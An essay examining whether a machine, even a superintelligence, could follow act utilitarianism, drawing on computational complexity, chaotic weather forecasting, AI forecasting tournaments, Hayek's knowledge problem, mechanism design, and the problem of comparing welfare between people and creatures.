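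Stenseke's claim that a perfect moral machine is "impossible" is too strong if it means that no machine could always act rightly. With enough time, a computer can solve any of the finite problems above. Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that solves every possible problem of a certain kind, but a real machine will face only the problems that come up in one history. Some program would answer all of these correctly, since a program can be just a list of answers, though nobody would know how to write or recognise it. The results do rule out a general method that we could trust to find the best act quickly in every situation.

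### Duties and virtues

Stenseke denies that these results count against utilitarianism and in favour of its rivals. A rule of the form "if X, do Y" is quick to follow only if the machine can recognise X and Y is always the right response. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting people. A robot in a classroom could harm a child in countless ways and would have to predict many of them, so following the same rule requires some of the foresight that utilitarianism requires. Machines that reason about duties in the more expressive formal logics also face questions that are intractable or undecidable.

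Virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, appears to avoid calculation altogether. Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience, so Stenseke analyses a virtuous machine as one that learns. Suppose it has to learn to recognise courage from labelled examples. If the correct definition is one of a million it can represent, a standard formula gives the number of examples it needs to be 95% sure of finding a definition that is wrong no more than 1% of the time:

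(1 / 0.01) × ln(1,000,000 / 0.05) ≈ 1,700

That is surprisingly few examples, but for some kinds of definition, finding one that fits them is NP-hard. The formula also assumes that new cases resemble the examples and that the correct definition is on the machine's list.

Without such assumptions, no method of learning does better on average than guessing. Stenseke illustrates this with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences of weather. Whatever method the program uses, it will get all three days right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three sequences and none right in one. If all eight are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average. Real weather has patterns, so some methods do better. But a machine that learns about courage needs assumptions about the patterns in human conduct,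 and someone has to justify them.

This doesn't make Stenseke pessimistic about moral machines. His doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), develops a framework for machines based on virtue ethics. He thinks designers should aim for the best behaviour possible with limited resources, much as other researchers look for the best program a given computer can run.

He also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis. Its normative form is that if a moral theory is meant to guide an agent's actions, the problems she must solve to follow it should be tractable with the resources she has. Utilitarians who separate the standard of rightness from the method of deciding can accept the thesis for methods while keeping V(a) as the standard.

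### Better than people without being perfect

Complexity results apply to human brains too if brains are a kind of computer, as many cognitive scientists assume, so they are no reason to expect people to do better than machines. Stenseke expects AI to do better than people at many tasks involved in ethical decisions, but still to be limited by the complexity of the world.

Suppose the best available plan is worth 100 units of welfare, a person's plan is worth 40 and a machine's is worth 90. Act utilitarianism implies that both the person and the machine act wrongly, since neither chooses the best plan. But the machine's plan would produce more than twice as much welfare as the person's, so a utilitarian would have strong reason to let the machine choose.

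Computer programs easily beat the best human players at chess and Go, even though nobody has worked out perfect play for either game and there are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all. Act utilitarianism requires the best possible act, but the people an agent helps would be better off with a machine that chose very well, though not perfectly.

The comparison also shows that the machine needs more than speed. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself and record who won each one, because the rules are known and every game ends, but history happens only once. A computer with unlimited speed could do every finite calculation described here instantly, but its answers would be only as good as its information about the world. In some systems, such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting data can ruin a forecast within weeks. The computer would also need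 information about what matters to the people affected.

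## How far greater intelligence extends foresight

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to predict the results of policies better than any human, but the complexity results imply that even a superintelligence couldn't do every calculation. We can't tell from either claim how far ahead it could predict, because that depends on whether reasoning, data or the world itself limits foresight.

A gambler betting on a bent coin can run into all three limits. Suppose he has watched 100 tosses and seen 62 heads. If he bets on tails because he thinks tails is due, he is reasoning badly, and a cleverer gambler would do better with the same evidence. But even the cleverest gambler can't tell whether the coin lands heads 57% of the time or 67% without watching more tosses. After a million tosses he may know that the figure is 60%, but he will still lose four bets in ten.

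People can easily mistake missing data for chance. Someone who could measure a coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb, for example, might correctly predict nearly every toss.

### How errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an error of e₀ today becomes e₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after

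T = d × log₂(E / e₀) days

Suppose errors in temperature double every two days, today's readings are within 0.1 degrees of the truth, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 degrees. The error reaches that size after six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. A superintelligence could design better instruments, but readings a thousand times more precise would allow only about ten more doublings, or 20 more days. Each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, so extending the forecast by a year would require readings about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

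In this example, the agent can always forecast further ahead by making the first error small enough. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some systems have a finite horizon, beyond which no forecast can reach however small the first error is. This happens when errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose errors in weather features 500 kilometres across take four days to ruin the forecast for a continent. Errors in 250-kilometre features take two days to spread to the 500-kilometre ones, errors in 125-kilometre features take one day to spread to the 250-kilometre ones, and so on, with the time halving at each step. Observing everything down to 500 kilometres then gives a forecast of four days. Observing smaller and smaller features extends it to six days, then seven, then seven and a half, but never to eight.

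The usual estimate of how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early computer model errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in real weather, as he later acknowledged, so it is more useful as an illustration of a finite horizon than as an estimate of its length. In more recent studies, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical starting points. The two runs stopped growing apart after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

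### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from reconstructions of the weather between 1979 and 2015. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast to 14 days.

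On average, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and even the least successful had 77% less. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful by the normal standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that, with the right starting conditions, a forecast can follow the real weather for a month, and suggest that small-scale errors may hardly affect the large scales. But they found these conditions by looking at the weather they were trying to predict, and nobody yet knows how to find such conditions without hindsight. Their procedure could adjust more than ten million numbers for each forecast. These were only 1.6% of the numbers the forecast had to match, so the procedure wasn't simply copying the answer, but some of the adjustments may have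 made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the record of the weather. When they gave the same starting conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

A month of stability in GraphCast might not mean a month of stability in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, and trace this to training data that leave out small and fast events. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, but their errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the system itself. Networks that learned from complete data reproduced the rapid growth, but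 their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of the first group.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by different amounts of time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. It was accurate for 6.5 days, so the networks have apparently learned to simulate an atmosphere smoother than the real one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four newer AI models, concludes that such models need better physical constraints to predict the weather reliably.

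These experiments cast doubt on the two-week limit but don't overturn it. They also give a reason to distrust confident estimates of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. Current networks forecast it with about 40 years of data, partly because they learn the average effect of small events without tracking each one.

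To calculate expected value, an agent needs averages, which can be easier to forecast than individual events. We can forecast that July in Madrid will be hotter than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. But human history may have nothing as stable as a climate.

### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 American families, which had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family between a child's birth and the age of nine. Teams predicted six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction,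 whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions of 160 teams on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen.

The score, R², is the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everybody. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues found that the best models did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

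*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictions, points out that the scores are hard to compare from one outcome to another, because 21% of the carers whose outcomes the teams could see had lost a job but only 6% of the families had faced eviction. Still, the contest is good evidence that more sophisticated calculation adds little when the data come from a survey of a few thousand families.

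It can't show whether better data would help, because every team had the same data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for an answer by interviewing 40 of the families. A child's grades might fall because of a bad friendship, which a better survey could have asked about. They might also fall because of an accident that happened after the survey ended, which no questionnaire could have recorded.

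*Large language models predict cognition and education* suggests that different data can help. When analysed by AI systems, childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The researchers warn that these results may not hold for today's pupils. A superintelligence with access to everyone's messages might do better than the teams in the challenge, but it would still predict one life at a time, over a few years, for people who already exist.

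### Forecasts over years and decades

People also differ in how well they forecast public events. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

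We could take this to mean that their skill adds 240 days to the range of their forecasts or that it multiplies the range by five. Over a year, the choice makes no difference. But suppose we wanted a machine to forecast 2,500 years ahead, and could keep repeating the improvement that superforecasters achieved. If each improvement multiplies the range by five, the machine needs about five. If each adds 240 days, as more precise measurement would in a chaotic system, it needs about 3,800. If public events have a finite horizon, it could never forecast that far.

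Few long-range forecasts exist to help us choose. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so forecasts about most subjects would probably be less accurate.

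A more recent example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), its technical predictions held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI assistants, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is only one forecast, but it fits the idea that steady trends are easier to foresee than events that depend on many people's reactions to one another.

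*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) explains why skill may not carry over from months to decades. Forecasters improve by making predictions and seeing which come true, and someone who predicts 20 years ahead can do this only two or three times in a career. Forecasters may also learn habits from short-range questions, such as expecting things to change slowly, that work well for predictions a month ahead but often fail for predictions a generation ahead.

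### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

AI systems caught up with good human forecasters quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which the best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

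| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the professionals in mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own set of questions. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

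In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. But he has changed his mind about how close AI is to human forecasters. He used to think judgement gained from living in the world was essential, but now thinks people often rely on it because proper research takes too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. So part of the improvement comes from better use of data that were available to anyone with enough time.

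All the Cup's questions, such as what Brent crude oil would cost, had answers within four months. AI systems can also be asked for forecasts further ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and within minutes it put the chance at 7%. Nobody can score that answer for years. A forecaster at one of the AI companies told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting over periods of years, though good AI forecasters are too new for a proper test.

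A utilitarian agent also has to predict what difference her act would make, whereas the tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen. Patients who receive a strong drug may die more often than other patients because doctors give it to the sickest. Dr Jill could predict those deaths perfectly and still be wrong about whether to prescribe the drug. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts expect them to improve, but nobody has shown that they can reliably distinguish causes from correlations in the real world.

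### Improving a predictor from the inside

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) asks how much a machine could improve its predictions by rewriting its own program. He is responding to Bostrom's argument that a machine might make itself more intelligent at an ever-increasing rate. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is the effort applied divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system applies more effort and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if resistance also rises with intelligence, growth can settle to a steady rate.

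He then examines resistance in the case of prediction. An ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The predictor starts with a prior probability for the hypothesis, P(H), and revises it according to how well the hypothesis fits the data. Benthall identifies four ways the predictor could improve its result. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, but it can't choose one intelligently without learning something from data. Or it could get better data, but to do that it has to interact with the world.

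On this model, a machine can't gain foresight by thinking alone, so even the gambler's superintelligent friend has to watch the coin. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, make a similar point on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

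Benthall admits that his argument isn't decisive. It also applies more to an ideal predictor than to anything we might build. An ideal predictor has already considered every hypothesis, so it has nothing left to discover in old data, but real scientists often can still explain old data by thinking of a new theory. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and it took more than half a century for Einstein to explain why. A machine that thought of such theories sooner would predict better without new measurements.

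AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that learners differ enormously in how much they get from the same data. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades. It argues that there is no reason to think humans learn as much as possible from their data. Benthall's limits apply to a machine that does nothing but modify itself, but a superintelligence could also buy hardware or install sensors.

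His model is still useful for judging claims about the far future. A machine could collect far more data about how people behave today, but none about how they will behave in the year 4000. It would have to rely on theories that apply in both periods, and it could test them only on the past.

### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in events themselves. They think trained people already forecast nearly as well as this error allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

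Suppose a certain kind of candidate wins 70% of the time. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Someone who always says 70% has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who always says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so the perfectly calibrated forecaster does better by only 0.01. If most expert forecasts are like the second one, a superintelligence could improve on them very little.

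But the 0.21 is irreducible only for someone who can't tell these candidates apart. Suppose better evidence would show that two thirds of them each have a 95% chance of winning and the other third each have a 20% chance. A forecaster with that evidence would have an average error of about 0.085, less than half as much. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that we can't tell how random the world is while our understanding of it is limited. It cites the prediction of protein shapes, where people's accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before an AI system reached about 90%. Proteins are easier to predict than elections, since they fold the same way every time and forecasts don't affect how they fold.

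The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought political commentators were as good as forecasters could be. Superforecasters then beat the commentators, and teams of superforecasters with better tools beat individuals. The Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may be little room for improvement.

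The tournaments don't yet settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might match people but predict that it will stop there, and on the professionals' questions it has only matched them. The improvement from −20 to nearly zero within about a year makes it hard to believe that AI will stop exactly at that point.

### Steering instead of predicting

Power can partly replace foresight. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The gambler wouldn't need to predict the coin if he could turn it over after it landed, and a very powerful agent might not need to foresee the distant future if it could keep pushing events in the right direction.

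Suppose a satellite's distance from its proper position doubles every two days, and its operators can measure that distance to within a metre. If they leave it alone after one measurement, an error of a metre will grow to more than 1,000 kilometres in 40 days. If they measure again every two days and push the satellite back, it will never be more than about two metres out. They can keep doing this for as long as they have fuel, although they couldn't predict the satellite's path without these corrections beyond a few weeks. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a house warm all winter without a weather forecast, because it repeatedly measures the temperature and corrects it.

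Long-term influence probably doesn't require long-term prediction. An agent that wanted to prevent famine for the next thousand years wouldn't have to know in advance which harvests would fail or who would be alive. It could watch the harvests, store grain and send food where people needed it. It would also avoid most of the difficulty about effects on who comes to exist, since it could feed whoever did.

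But an agent that steers still needs short-range forecasts of what its acts will cause, just as the operators have to know which way each push will move the satellite. AI systems have a weak record at forecasts of this kind. The agent also has to notice its mistakes while it can still correct them, and no correction is possible after human extinction.

The agent also has to stay in control. If it steers for a century and then loses power to a rival, or if later versions of it adopt different aims, events will drift from where it left them. To be confident about the next 2,500 years, it would have to predict that it could keep its power and its goals for that long. Other people, unlike satellites, also resist control. A government that tried to control who met whom would make the future more predictable, but it would obviously reduce welfare.

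Even an agent that could steer the world perfectly would have to choose which outcome to aim for, and keeping the world on one good course doesn't show that no other course would have been better. But a rough comparison may be enough when the gap between outcomes is large, as in Bostrom's example of the pleasant computations, and the gap between having regular famines and having none is very large.

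### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could separate the three limits by changing one thing at a time. If they gave several generations of AI systems the same data and the same questions, any improvement would come from better reasoning. If they reran the Fragile Families Challenge this way and new systems still barely beat a simple formula using four facts, reasoning isn't limiting the predictions. They could then keep the system fixed and add essays, medical records or interviews. If accuracy stopped improving whatever they added, that would be evidence, though not proof, of randomness in the world.

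A weather forecaster would have to find Vonich and Hakim's improved starting conditions using only information available at the start. Reliable daily forecasts three or four weeks ahead would show that the two-week limit was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections and wars will fail if AI systems clearly beat professional teams for several seasons. It will look much more plausible if the scores stay near zero while AI keeps improving at other things.

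A record of how accurate forecasts are at one month, one year and five years would show how quickly accuracy falls with distance, and whether it falls more slowly for better systems or only starts higher. Researchers could get some of the longer-range evidence without waiting decades. Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which they would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. A system that knew of nothing after 1900 could make forecasts for 1901, 1925 and 2000. Researchers would have to check that no later information had slipped in, and choose the questions without hindsight about what turned out to matter.

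Testing whether an AI can predict what difference an act would make is harder, because we see only what follows from the act somebody chose. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can compare an AI's forecast with the range of results. We can't replay real history, so if a machine predicted which of two acts would be better for the next 2,500 years, we would have to judge the prediction by the machine's record over much shorter periods and by how fast its accuracy fell as those periods got longer.

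## What the agent would have to learn about everyone affected

An agent that could predict every event that would follow from each of its acts would know who would get a job, a flat or an operation. To add up welfare, it would also have to know how much each of these was worth to the person who got it, and often only that person can tell.

### Knowledge of time and place

Economists met a version of this problem when they argued about central planning. The economist Oskar Lange defended market socialism, and Hayek (1945) replied to him in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek grants that a planner who knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources would have only a problem of logic left to solve. But he thinks no planner could have this knowledge, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people.

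Hayek accepts that a group of experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but he is more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such facts can be out of date within a day. Statistics leave them out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A planner might know that a city has 400 spare hospital beds, but not that 30 of them are on a ward with a broken lift.

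Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they do it. Similarly, a nurse may recognize that a patient is frightened without knowing which signs showed it.

Hayek's solution is the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. A utilitarian can't rely on prices alone, because they depend on what people can pay. A rich man might pay £500 for a coat he will hardly wear, while a homeless man who badly needs one has only £5. Animals can't pay anything, and neither can people who aren't born yet.

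### A billion bundles

An agent might ask people for the missing information. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, calculated how much people would have to tell it for it to divide a set of different items, such as radio licences, in the way that gives the recipients the greatest total value. Nisan and Segal measure value in money, but the same counting applies to welfare.

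Items can be worth more or less together than apart, so each person has to value all 2^L − 1 bundles that can be made from L items. With 30 items, that is 1,073,741,823 bundles.

A clever questioner might hope to skip most of them. To see why this can fail, suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a tent and a stove:

| Division | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
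| Ann gets the tent, Bob the stove | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ann gets the stove, Bob the tent | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All four divisions are equally good. But if Ann valued any one of her three bundles slightly more, the only best division would be the one that gave her that bundle, and a questioner who hadn't asked about the bundle could miss that division. Whatever values Ann has for 30 items, Bob could have values that make every division equally good. Nisan and Segal use such cases to prove that any method which always finds the best division must sometimes pass on at least as many numbers as there are bundles, even if everyone is honest.

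They also prove that whoever finds the best division must have found supporting prices, at which each person is content with what she gets. Segal sees this as a formal version of Hayek's insight. But Hayek admired prices because they convey a lot of information briefly, and a list of separate prices for a billion bundles is far longer than a single price for tin.

Settling for a good division helps only up to a point. With two people, giving everything to whoever values the whole lot more achieves at least half the greatest possible total. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half with 40 items takes at least 138 billion bits of communication, which a typist would need 164 years to enter. A fast internet connection could carry that in under three minutes, but with 100 items it would need about 3 trillion years.

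These are worst cases, and the problem is much easier if the agent already knows that people's preferences have a simple form. For two people and 30 items, the minimum is:

| What the agent knows in advance | Numbers needed to be sure of the best division |
|---|---|
| Only that more items are never worse | 1,073,741,823 |
| Each item adds less to a larger bundle | 155,117,519 |
| The items are identical | 30 |
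| A bundle is worth the sum of its items | 30 |

One price per item is also enough if the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes anyone want less of another. Tea and coffee may meet this condition, but left and right shoes don't.

Approximation works better in some of these cases too. When an item adds less value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, the agent can hand out items one at a time, giving each to whoever gains most from it. This takes only 60 numbers and guarantees at least half the greatest total. With a million identical meals, finding the exact best division can take a million numbers, but if both people value the whole stock equally, about 4,000 bits are enough to get within 1% of the best total.

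Many of the things that matter most to welfare are, like a left shoe and a right shoe, worth little without each other. A wheelchair is worth little without a ramp, and a course of treatment may be useless to someone who can't get time off work. Nisan and Segal also assume that each person cares only about her own bundle. If a mother cares which of her two children gets each item she doesn't keep, she has to value 3³⁰ ways of dividing the 30 items, or about 206 trillion.

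### Getting honest answers

People may also have reasons to lie. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's explanation of that year's economics award, gives the example of Erika, who might sell her piano to Peter. They should trade whenever the piano is worth more to him than to her. Suppose each writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if Peter's is higher. Erika then has a reason to overstate what the piano is worth to her, and Peter has a reason to understate what it is worth to him.

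If Peter and Erika are each equally likely to value the piano at any amount from £0 to £1,000, in the best outcome of this procedure they trade only when Peter values it at least £250 more than Erika does. They miss about 44% of the trades that would benefit them both, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gain.

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good results. One of its main findings is that if any set of rules can achieve a result, so can rules under which people report the truth. This makes it possible to prove that no rules can achieve certain results. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary arrangement between Erika and Peter can produce every worthwhile trade, unless somebody else subsidises it.

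In other cases, payments can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a village can build a playground or plant a garden. Ann would pay £50 to have the playground instead of the garden, while Bob would pay £30 and Cara £40 to have the garden. The garden wins by £70 to £50. Each person then pays an amount equal to the loss their report caused the others. Without Cara, the playground would have won by £50 to £30, so she pays £20. Without Bob, it would have won by £50 to £40, so he pays £10. Ann pays nothing, and she would gain nothing by exaggerating. If she claimed £80, she would get the playground but have to pay £70 for something worth £50 to her.

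Nisan and Segal describe a simpler version that pays each person whatever the others report gaining. Each person's gain plus the payment equals the total gain, so even a selfish person has a utilitarian's reason to tell the truth. The payments are very expensive, and charges like Cara's are a way to recover the cost.

These schemes are vulnerable to collusion. If Bob and Cara secretly agree to claim £100 each, neither changes the result alone, so they get the garden for free. Honesty is harder to secure if no money changes hands. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every voting system with no dictator, no element of chance and at least three possible results sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting her preferences. For example, she might vote for her second choice to keep out her third.

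Even if everyone in the village is honest, the agent learns only what they would pay. Ann may have offered £50 because she is rich rather than because she would benefit a lot.

### One person's unit and another's

We can still learn quite a lot from the choices Jones and Smith each make, even though these choices don't show which of them wants something more. Suppose they are going on a trip together, and Jones prefers the sea to the mountains while Smith prefers the mountains. If Jones is indifferent between a museum and a gamble with a 60% chance of the sea and a 40% chance of the mountains, we can put the museum at 0.6 on a scale where the mountains are 0 and the sea is 1. Suppose the museum is at 0.5 on Smith's scale, where the mountains are 1 and the sea is 0.

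| Trip | Jones | Smith | Total if their units are equal | Total if Smith's unit is worth three of Jones's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Museum | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The museum is the best choice if Smith's and Jones's units are equal, and the mountains are best if one of Smith's units is worth three of Jones's. Both assumptions are consistent with every choice either of them would make.

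The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known utilitarian answer in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that if individuals and an impartial observer all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, the observer must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine how many of Jones's units equal one of Smith's.

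Harsanyi suggested finding the weights by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. We do this whenever we decide which of two friends needs our help more. He thought people react differently because of differences in things like upbringing and biology. If we knew exactly how these causes work, we could say how anyone would feel in any situation.

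Comparing two people's feelings relies on the assumption that people who were alike in every relevant way would feel the same, which no experiment could prove. The assumption is hard to doubt when two brothers have the same toothache. But it helps less when people are very different, because we also have to know how much each difference affects what they feel.

### Predicting people who respond to each other

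The agent also has to predict what other people will do, and they may be trying to predict the agent. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people called Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and can't influence whether the other pushes his. The total value of the result is:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

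Whiff and Poof each ought to push if the other does, and ought not to if the other doesn't. So if neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, and has acted rightly according to act utilitarianism. Yet together they have produced 4 units less than they could have. They would still end up with 6 units even if each foresaw perfectly that the other wouldn't push, so Regan stresses that this problem is different from the usual complaint that the theory is hard to apply.

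Regan argues that act utilitarianism doesn't tell both of them to push, though it seems obvious that they should. One suggestion, which works only for some payoffs, is that each should treat the other as equally likely to push or not. Here, pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has one of 3, so both push. But if the result were worth 5 instead of 0 when only Whiff pushes, the same reasoning would lead Whiff to push (7.5 against 3) and Poof not to (5.5 against 5). They would get 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

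Regan argues that a promise does not remove the difficulty either, because if Poof breaks his promise, Whiff does best by breaking his too. This is right if we judge acts by actual consequences, but a promise can be enough for an agent who goes by expected value. In the original case, Whiff should push if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5%, and most people's promises are more reliable than that.

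Regan's own theory requires each agent to find out who else is willing to co-operate and then do his part in the best plan for that group. To follow it, Whiff has to learn what Poof is willing to do, which may depend on what Poof thinks of him. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* says more generally that we get no useful advice from the principle of utility alone unless we know something about how others are likely to act. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, adds that what others do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Whiff and Poof can't complete their predictions of each other if each needs the other's prediction first.

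### Who counts

The agent also needs to know whose welfare to include. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gives insects as an example of something that could overturn a utilitarian's plans. If insects are sentient, a policy's effect on them might matter more than its effect on people, because there are so many of them. Bostrom says only that it isn't obvious which effect matters more.

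A made-up example shows how much can depend on whether insects are sentient. Suppose that spraying a crop would benefit 10,000 people by 1 unit each and kill 10 billion insects, and that each insect would lose 0.001 units if insects are sentient.

| Probability that insects are sentient | Expected loss to insects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | +9,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 100,000 | −90,000 |
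| 10% | 1,000,000 | −990,000 |

An agent could spend years finding out exactly how much each of the 10,000 people would gain, and improve its estimate of their benefit by a few hundred units. Raising its figure for insects from 0.1% to 1% would change the total by 90,000. The loss in the table could also be a gain, because killing insects painlessly might increase total welfare if most of their lives contain more suffering than pleasure.

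Bostrom's other example is subprocesses within AI systems. A machine may contain learning algorithms that work through rewards, and he thinks some of these could matter morally. The machine might run them so many times that they dominated the sum. An agent working out whether to spray the crop would then have to count the processes running inside itself during the calculation.

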